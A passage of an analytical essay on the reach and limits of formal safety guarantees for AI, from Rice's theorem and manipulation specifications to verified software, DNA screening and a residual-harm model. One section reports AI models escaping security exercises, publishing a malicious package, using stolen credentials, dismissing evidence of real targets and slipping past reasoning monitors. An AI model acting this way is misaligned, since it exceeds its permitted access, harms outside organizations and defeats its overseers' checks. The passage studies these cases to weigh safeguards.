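This system provably never gives an output that the judge rejects, however strange M is. Both programs have to finish, but a developer can ensure this by limiting the length of a chatbot's replies or the number of steps an agent takes. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge. It is trivial to define a judge that enforces a length limit. Nobody knows how to define one that recognizes good career advice, and Rice's theorem has no bearing on that problem.

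*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues, against Melo and colleagues, that the limit is permanent. The paper grants that an algorithm can check one fixed, finite system, though perhaps far too slowly to be practical. But no algorithm can decide whether a safety condition holds across all possible finite systems, or whether an arbitrary system that rewrites itself will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting safety certificate.

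The best reply is that a gatekeeper can allow a new version to run only if it comes with a proof that it meets the old safety condition, so the gatekeeper doesn't need to classify every possible change. This would block some safe improvements for which nobody had found a proof. Gumbau Mezquita rightly counts such restrictions as a loss of generality, but "general" in that paper means free to rewrite itself without limits. An assistant with fixed weights would count as narrow even if it could discuss any subject, so the theorem doesn't separate conversation from other uses.

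Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervising one AGI with another only moves the problem, because any supervisor able to audit an AGI must itself be an AGI. That may be true of a supervisor that has to judge behaviour unaided, but a checker that receives a proof doesn't need to be an AGI. Con-leche, for example, could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without being able to discover one.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes a related argument that sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable, based on results by Gödel and Turing. But a guarantee only requires behaviour to stay within a limit, which is possible even for an unpredictable system, like the temperature in Ammann's reply to Dickson.

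Rice's theorem thus proves that a universal test is impossible. It does not show that systems are impossible or particularly difficult to verify when engineers design them around a proof.

### What Gödel's completeness theorem leaves out

Tegmark and Omohundro appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that the limit is not permanent. In 2024, Omohundro wrote that the theorem guarantees a formal proof of any safety property a system has. But the theorem covers only statements that are true in every structure that satisfies the axioms, and a statement can be true in the real world without being true in all of those structures.

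Suppose an assistant never reveals a customer's home address because the only database it can read happens to contain no addresses. If the axioms describe the assistant's program but not the contents of the database, they also allow a database that contains addresses. The assistant is safe, but its safety can't be proved until somebody adds an axiom that the database contains no addresses.

Omohundro's claim holds for a computer with a finite number of states, because engineers can in principle write down everything relevant about it. He was mainly concerned with infrastructure, such as software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secret keys, and his argument suits those systems fairly well. But he also wanted social mechanisms that adversaries cannot manipulate, and a complete description of those would have to include the people in them.

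The completeness theorem doesn't support the claim that the limit is permanent either. The argument assumes that people have already formalized the property. If the property also follows from their axioms, a proof exists, and the remaining difficulty is finding it, which AI has recently made much easier.

Some critics cite Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent, checkable set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. A few safe AI systems may therefore have no proof of safety, but developers can choose another design that has one, just as an engineer can avoid a bridge design that nobody knows how to analyse.

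### Words without an agreed meaning

"Manipulate" is harder to formalize than any term in arithmetic. Suppose an assistant tries to persuade a smoker to quit by telling them how much their children would miss them. Some people would call this honest persuasion, others would call it manipulation, and many would be unsure. A formula has to classify every case as manipulation or not, so if ordinary usage has no sharp boundary, no formula can match it exactly.

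Of the arguments so far, this comes closest to showing that something about conversation is permanently beyond formalization. But a guarantee just needs a precise condition that only clearly acceptable replies satisfy, even if it excludes other acceptable ones. Lawmakers do something similar when they replace "drunk" with a blood alcohol limit. The limit catches some people who could drive safely, but police can test whether a driver is over it.

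Nobody has found a condition that reliably excludes manipulation by an AI assistant and still permits ordinary advice. A list of approved replies is too restrictive, and a rule that every sentence must be true still allows manipulation with carefully chosen facts. The lack of a workable condition is evidence that the problem is hard, and perhaps that it will remain hard.

People can also disagree about clear cases, and a more precise definition would not resolve those disagreements. One person may consider any appeal to guilt unacceptable, while another thinks a good friend would make one. A cautious developer could allow only replies that every group accepts. If each group rejected 10% of replies independently of the others, ten groups would all accept about 35% of replies, but fifty groups would all accept only 0.5%. Real groups would agree more often, so the developer could allow more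 replies.

Ammann is interested in bargaining methods that combine people's attitudes to risk into one specification, even where those attitudes are partly unknown. This could give people a rule they consider legitimate without requiring them to agree on what "manipulation" means. A proof would then guarantee that an assistant follows the compromise, but someone who wanted a stricter rule could still feel manipulated. Letting each user choose a rule would avoid some of these disputes, but users would need to know which kinds of influence they are vulnerable to.

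### Unforeseen help and unforeseen harm

In the 2024 exchange about mental influence, a critic doubted that a specification could allow help nobody had thought of while excluding unforeseen harm. The Riemann proof and code translation are counterexamples to the general version of this claim, because in both cases the specification covers everything that matters about the result.

Advice is different because facts that matter may be missing from the conversation. Suppose two users send the same message asking whether to accept a job in Leeds, and the assistant tells both to take it. This is good advice for one user, but the other has a violent former partner in Leeds and hasn't mentioned it. A rule based only on the conversation must treat the two cases alike, so it either allows the harmful reply or blocks the helpful one.

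This shows a narrow impossibility, that no verifier can guarantee advice suits every user when the relevant facts are missing from everything the verifier can read. Better theorem proving would not remove this limit, which will last as long as people keep things from their assistants, often for good reason.

The best reply is that the assistant can ask whether the user has any reason to avoid Leeds, or make its advice conditional on there being none. Also, although certainty about an individual is impossible, a statistical limit across all users remains possible if there are reliable data on how common such hidden reasons are.

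### A partial rule against manipulation

Consider an assistant that handles cancellations for a photo-sharing service. A user who seems lonely writes, "I want to cancel my subscription." The company wants a guarantee that its assistant does not manipulate people into staying. Its engineers could require that every reply:

- makes no factual claim that the company's records don't support
- mentions a deadline only if the user's account really has one
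- includes a working button for cancelling
- stays the same whatever the company's other data suggest about the user's mood

The last rule has a neat mathematical form. Let q be the user's message, v the company's estimate of their mood, and R the reply:

R(q, v) = R(q, v′) for every v and v′

Computer scientists call a property like this non-interference. Engineers could prove it by showing that no information about the mood estimate reaches the part of the system that writes the reply, without having to define loneliness or predict how a lonely person reacts. They could also prove that the button is always present. The rule about factual claims is harder to enforce, because a model has to extract the claims from the text and may misread them.

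These rules would stop the assistant from writing "All your photos will disappear tonight" when they won't. They would also stop it from saving its most emotional appeals for users who seem lonely based on other data. Both guarantees are worthwhile, since these are common ways to pressure customers.

But the assistant could still write, "Your friends shared 14 photos of you this year. Are you sure you want to lose touch?" The number is correct, the second sentence is a question, and every user in the same position could receive the same text. The assistant could also fail to mention a free plan that would let the user keep their photos. The engineers could add a rule about free plans once somebody noticed the omission, but they can't list every fact a fair reply should include. The user's message may also reveal their mood, and the non-interference rule doesn't stop the assistant from exploiting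 it.

The rules would also block some kindness. If the company knew from an earlier conversation that the user was grieving, the assistant could not use that to choose gentler words. An exception for kindness would require a way to distinguish a gentle reply from one that exploits grief.

The back-translation method of Amster and colleagues should detect that these rules are narrower than "does not manipulate". One model could describe the rules in English, and another could flag that they don't cover flattery, guilt or selective facts. The company would then have reason not to advertise the proof as a guarantee of no manipulation, but the method wouldn't supply the missing rules.

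Asking users is also less reliable here than in programming. TiCoder works because a person can see that a list isn't the one they wanted. But a user whom an assistant has manipulated may sincerely approve of its reply. Other people could judge the conversation instead, though they would know less about what the user wanted.

A more ambitious rule would compare the reply with a plain cancellation page, in the way that Ammann suggests comparing the risk of harm with what would happen if a system did nothing:

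P(user stays against their considered wishes, after the reply) − P(the same, after the plain page) ≤ 1%

This rule would apply to flattery, guilt and omissions without listing them. To use it, the company would have to define "considered wishes" and model how customers react. It could instead run a trial and ask users a month later a question such as "Do you regret staying?" Suppose that 8% of 1,000 users who saw the assistant's reply stayed and regretted it, compared with 5% of 1,000 who saw the plain page. The measured increase is 3 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 5.2, so the trial wouldn't show whether the assistant had met the 1% limit.

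A larger trial would narrow that range, but it would still measure an average over the participants. It would also miss anyone who had no regrets because the assistant had convinced them that their friends would otherwise forget them.

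## 2026: whether guarantees matter if the most dangerous uses lie outside them

Even if every power grid, bank and hospital in a country ran on software proven safe, a foreign government could still use AI to win over millions of voters. Someone planning an attack could still ask a chatbot for advice, and a company could still have AI systems design their successors and end up with one that nobody can control. The harm from persuasion and advice depends on what people do after reading a text, and nobody has a sound model of that. In AI research, engineers could prove that a training program does the arithmetic they intended, but they could not prove how the trained system will behave.

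Guarantees may even be easiest to get where people need them least. Engineers can write a specification for a grid controller because they have spent decades learning how grids fail, and the same knowledge already makes grids fairly safe. Work on proofs could draw money and skilled people away from more serious dangers and leave the public feeling safer than it is.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on how much of the risk formal guarantees cover. Nobody has measured that, and it can't be inferred from the share of conversations a verifier could check. There is some evidence about the individual dangers.

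### How far AI can change people's minds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. They shifted participants' ratings by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

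The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but those claims were less accurate. In the most persuasive combination, 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. Persuasion also does not require the largest models. When the team had a small open model write at least 12 drafts of each message and used a second model to pick the most persuasive one, the small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

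Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched newer models against elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. But when the team contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants were also volunteers in paid studies, and few people may otherwise choose to argue about politics with a machine at length.

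These experiments show that AI can change opinions, but a changed opinion isn't necessarily a harm. They don't measure how much harm AI persuasion does, or how its effects add up for someone who talks with an assistant every day.

No existing guarantee could have limited how far the participants' opinions moved. Even a guarantee of truth would probably have helped less than one might expect, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion in the 2026 study. Deleting false claims might leave people better informed but almost as easy to persuade.

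A much cruder rule, a cap on the length and speed of messages, might work better. In one condition, the team held the AI to a human debater's pace, with about 55 words per message and a 92-second wait before each. Its effect fell 4.2 points, from about 14 to about 10, and it no longer did better than debaters who had practised against it. The researchers controlled the length with a prompt, but a program can count words and seconds exactly, so a gatekeeper could guarantee such a cap without any model of the reader. However, the cap would make the assistant less useful for explaining a tax form, and a political campaign running its own copy of an open model would leave it out.

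### Whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology

The largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory found no clear benefit for beginners. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups for eight weeks. One group could use the internet and leading AI models without their usual safety filters, while the other could use only the internet. The tasks stood in for the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

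The trial had too few successes to rule out a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range was again wide and included no effect. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

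Written tests had suggested a greater danger. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial suggests that beginners can't easily turn such knowledge into laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, also describes two earlier studies that found no significant benefit. People with some training might do better. The review points out that people with basic university biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

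The models in the trial dated from mid-2025, so its result may no longer hold. The newest trial, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* of November 2026, was very small, found no significant difference and compared the Beam model with another AI model, Kimi K3, instead of with the internet alone. The report concludes that neither model materially helps novices, but the trial can't establish that.

No formal guarantee could have bounded the harm from this kind of advice, since the harm depends on what the reader does next. A certificate that an assistant rarely leaves its permitted subject would be useful for a tax chatbot but not for a biology tutor, whose subject may include such advice. However, an attacker needs materials as well as advice, and a supplier can check an order without knowing about the conversation that led to it.

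### When Claude entered real systems

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

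In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), 15 real systems ran the package within about an hour. The model then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise and continued.

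Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. The models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and they pursued the task recklessly. They did not try to hide what they had done or pursue goals beyond the exercise.

A formal guarantee could have applied here much more directly than to persuasion or biology. "No message from these machines reaches an outside address" is a rule about inputs and outputs, and a verifier can check it against a network's settings. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. Such a rule also doesn't depend on why a model acts as it does, so a firewall would have blocked the PyPI upload regardless of the model's reasoning. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed this case because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

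A proof about the intended network would not have prevented the incidents. Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises both thought the machines were isolated, and a proof based on that design would have reached the same wrong conclusion. A better safeguard would be a program that reads the actual settings and blocks an exercise from starting until it has proved that the machines are isolated. It would still fail if somebody connected the machines by a route the settings don't show.

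Two other incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026 called for different guarantees. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw, a kind of failure that verified software can rule out. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, so isolation was not an option and a gatekeeper would have needed a list of permitted targets.

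The organizations whose systems Claude entered could also have protected themselves, but only partly with proofs. Claude guessed weak passwords, used pages that required no login and, in one case, typed database commands into a form that ran them. A proof can rule out that last flaw, but a login program that has been proven correct will still admit anyone who guesses the password.

### What happened when hackers attacked verified software

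The incidents suggest that guarantees can still matter. Even if nobody can verify what an AI system will say or attempt, engineers can verify the systems it would have to get through to cause harm. Such a guarantee holds whichever AI model an attacker uses.

The best evidence comes from HACMS, a programme run by the American military research agency DARPA, to which Dalrymple compared his own project. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how professional hackers first attacked ordinary vehicles, including a small quadcopter. The hackers had six weeks and all the source code, and they took over the quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator and crashing the operator's computer.

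The HACMS engineers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software and proved several properties of it, including that the quadcopter would discard any command without valid authentication. The hackers got another six weeks with the new code and could not break in.

For the next test, the engineers added seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can reach. Its designers had proved that its code does exactly what its specification requires and that it can keep programs in separate partitions. The engineers put the flight-critical communications in one partition and an unverified camera program in the other. The hackers again failed to break in from outside. In a harder test, they were given full control of the camera partition. They destroyed the camera program but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. They also failed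 against a full-size helicopter and, according to DARPA's *HACMS*, tried again while it was flying with two test pilots on board.

An AI system could replace the camera program. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran unmodified software for a group of drones inside a virtual machine on seL4, in a simulated surveillance mission. The kernel guaranteed control over all of the software's inputs and outputs. An AI agent in such a partition might still reason badly or give terrible advice, but it could only reach what its owners had connected to it.

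### Cost, stolen passwords and false confidence

Proofs of this kind have required a lot of work. Fisher and colleagues report that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and that its proof has about 480,000. Designing and writing the code took two person-years, the proof took another 11, and improving the team's tools took nine more. Ammann writes that the effort has historically scaled poorly as systems grow but that AI could change this, which is one reason ARIA turned to cybersecurity. If AI writes the proofs, the largest part of the human effort should fall sharply.

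Engineers also don't have to verify everything. In the second HACMS test, the camera program was as insecure as before, but the partition contained the damage. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) estimates that roughly 80% of publicly listed software vulnerabilities involve parsing, the step in which a program reads its input, so verifying that step alone could remove many of them. Someone still has to write the specifications and replace or enclose the old software. DARPA lists the steep learning curve and larger upfront investment among the remaining drawbacks.

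Attackers can often get past software by deceiving the people who use it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group, apparently Russian, that used Claude to automate much of its work. The group got into email accounts mainly by tricking people into approving a sign-in on a genuine login page. A provably correct email server would still have let the group in, because its specification required it to accept approved sign-ins. In another case, a criminal collected 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found, so the report doesn't show how common these methods are.

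HACMS had a similar gap. Its engineers proved that the quadcopter would eventually act on any authenticated, well-formed command that reached it. If an AI system persuades the operator to send a disastrous command, the proof guarantees that the quadcopter will carry it out. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that the programme did not address commands that look harmless but cause a failure. A later version included a verified limit on where the quadcopter could fly, which would stop some of these commands. The programme also assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers could not touch the vehicle.

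People may forget such assumptions once they have a proof. DARPA writes that a proof that software does only what it should "implies someone cannot hack it", which is too strong. Fisher and colleagues are more careful and give an example of what can go wrong. In 2011, the computer scientist John Regehr reported 325 bugs in compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions for a processor. Some were in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, but these were in an unverified part and in the proof's model of the hardware. In the verified middle part, Regehr found none of the bugs that he had found in every other compiler. CompCert's users therefore needed to know what the proof covered.

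Unverified systems can inspire false confidence too. Boeing's engineers were sure their helicopter was immune to cyberattack before the HACMS hackers took control of its flight computer.

### Proofs that rivals can check

Verified software does little about the danger that AI systems design ever more powerful successors. To address this danger, proponents suggest using proofs to support agreements between competitors. Ammann argues that a proof lets parties check a claim without trusting each other. For example, two countries might agree to limit the computing power that any data centre uses to train one model. Each could then supply a proof that its machines had stayed below the limit. A zero-knowledge proof would allow this without revealing what the machines had computed.

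Such an agreement would restrict AI research without anyone having to define dangerous research. It could also change the incentives in Dalrymple's model of a race between two developers, in which each should choose safe design only if the other is at least 57% likely to do the same. Proof of compliance could give each developer that confidence in the other.

Even with better mathematics, the parties would still need inspections or intelligence, because a proof about the declared data centres does not cover a secret one.

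Second, computing power is only a proxy for danger. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, after three years a system within a fixed limit could have abilities that once took eight times as much. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would give them another reason to leave the agreement.

Competition makes agreement harder. A company that accepts limits may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country may fear losing ground to a rival. A proof removes the excuse that nobody could check an agreement, but it doesn't give a party that believes it can win the race any reason to agree.

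### Screening DNA orders

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds doubted that anyone could prove a DNA sequence safe, because a proof would require quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art and scientists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

Ammann replied by narrowing the question to whether a virus can enter human cells, which it must do to infect someone. Entry requires one of the virus's proteins to interact with a protein on the cell's surface, and a program could examine every such pair. If no pair allowed entry, the virus could not infect people, and nobody would have to predict an illness. This sound overapproximation would reject some harmless sequences, including useful gene therapies, but it would never pass a virus that can infect people. Ammann would permit many of the rejected sequences once scientists had an antibody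 ready for each. She accepts that all of this is too hard for current technology.

The check would be sound only if the program never missed a pair that allows entry. AI predictions of protein interactions are estimates, so a screen based on them would be a statistical safeguard at best. The rule also covers only viruses that infect people, so toxins and crop diseases would need their own rules.

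Conservative screening of DNA synthesis orders could be worthwhile even without a proof, because experts can review the false alarms and most customers can wait a day. Suppose that suppliers receive a million orders a year and an AI system sends every order it can't confirm as safe to an expert. If that is 5% of orders and each takes half an hour to review, the work comes to 25,000 hours a year, or about 15 full-time jobs. The same caution would be unworkable for an assistant that sends a billion replies a day, because reviewing 5% of them for one minute each would take more than 100,000 people working eight hours a day.

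The safeguard fails if an attacker can buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. Unverified screening is also cheaper, so suppliers might not adopt a stricter kind unless the law required it.

### An illustrative model of the harm that remains

A simple model shows how much these indirect protections could matter. Its numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Let c be the share of expected harm from AI that comes from uses with a formal guarantee. If the guarantees work perfectly, 1 − c of the expected harm remains.

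Some of the remaining harm has to pass through a system that engineers could harden, such as a bank's servers or a DNA supplier's order desk. Let s be that share, and let d be the fraction of it that still gets through after hardening. The harm left is then:

harm left = (1 − c) × (1 − s × (1 − d))

Suppose that c is 0.2, s is 0.5 and d is 0.2. Direct guarantees alone would leave 0.80 of the original harm. Hardening stops 80% of half the remaining harm, or 40% of it, leaving 0.80 × 0.60, or 0.48. In this example, hardening prevents more harm than the direct guarantees do, although nobody has verified the dangerous uses themselves.

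| Change to the example | Harm left |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.48 |
| Hardened systems let nothing through (d = 0) | 0.40 |
| Most of the remaining harm must pass through them (s = 0.8) | 0.29 |
| Little of it must pass through them (s = 0.1) | 0.74 |
| No direct guarantees at all (c = 0) | 0.60 |
| Twice as much direct coverage (c = 0.4) | 0.36 |

Perfecting the hardened systems helps surprisingly little, because half of the remaining harm doesn't involve them. Starting from the example's values, raising s by ten percentage points lowers the remaining harm by 6.4 points, raising c by ten lowers it by 6, and cutting d by ten lowers it by only 4.

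Cost and attackers' ingenuity both reduce the benefit of hardened systems. If cost means that these systems handle only half of the harm they could, the remaining harm rises from 0.48 to 0.64. It also rises to 0.64 if everyone adopts them but half of the blocked attempts succeed by another route, such as a stolen password. With both problems, it is 0.72. Determined people look for other routes, and AI systems may too. When Mythos 5 could not get the phone number it needed for an email account, it found an email provider that didn't require one.

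False confidence could cancel the benefit. Organizations might trust their hardened systems so much that they give AI more access and power elsewhere. If this increased the remaining harm by two-thirds, the harm would rise from 0.48 back to 0.80.

The value of s depends mostly on which dangers are largest. Suppose that 70% of the harm from biological attacks has to pass through a hardened system, along with 90% of the harm from hacking, 40% from AI research and none from persuasion. If the four dangers are equally large, s is 0.5, as in the example. If persuasion accounts for 70% of the harm and the others for 10% each, s falls to 0.2 and the remaining harm rises to 0.67. If persuasion accounts for 10% and the others for 30% each, s is 0.6 and the remaining harm is about 0.42. The persuasion experiments can't show which case is closest to reality, because they measured changes in opinion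 and donations, not harm.
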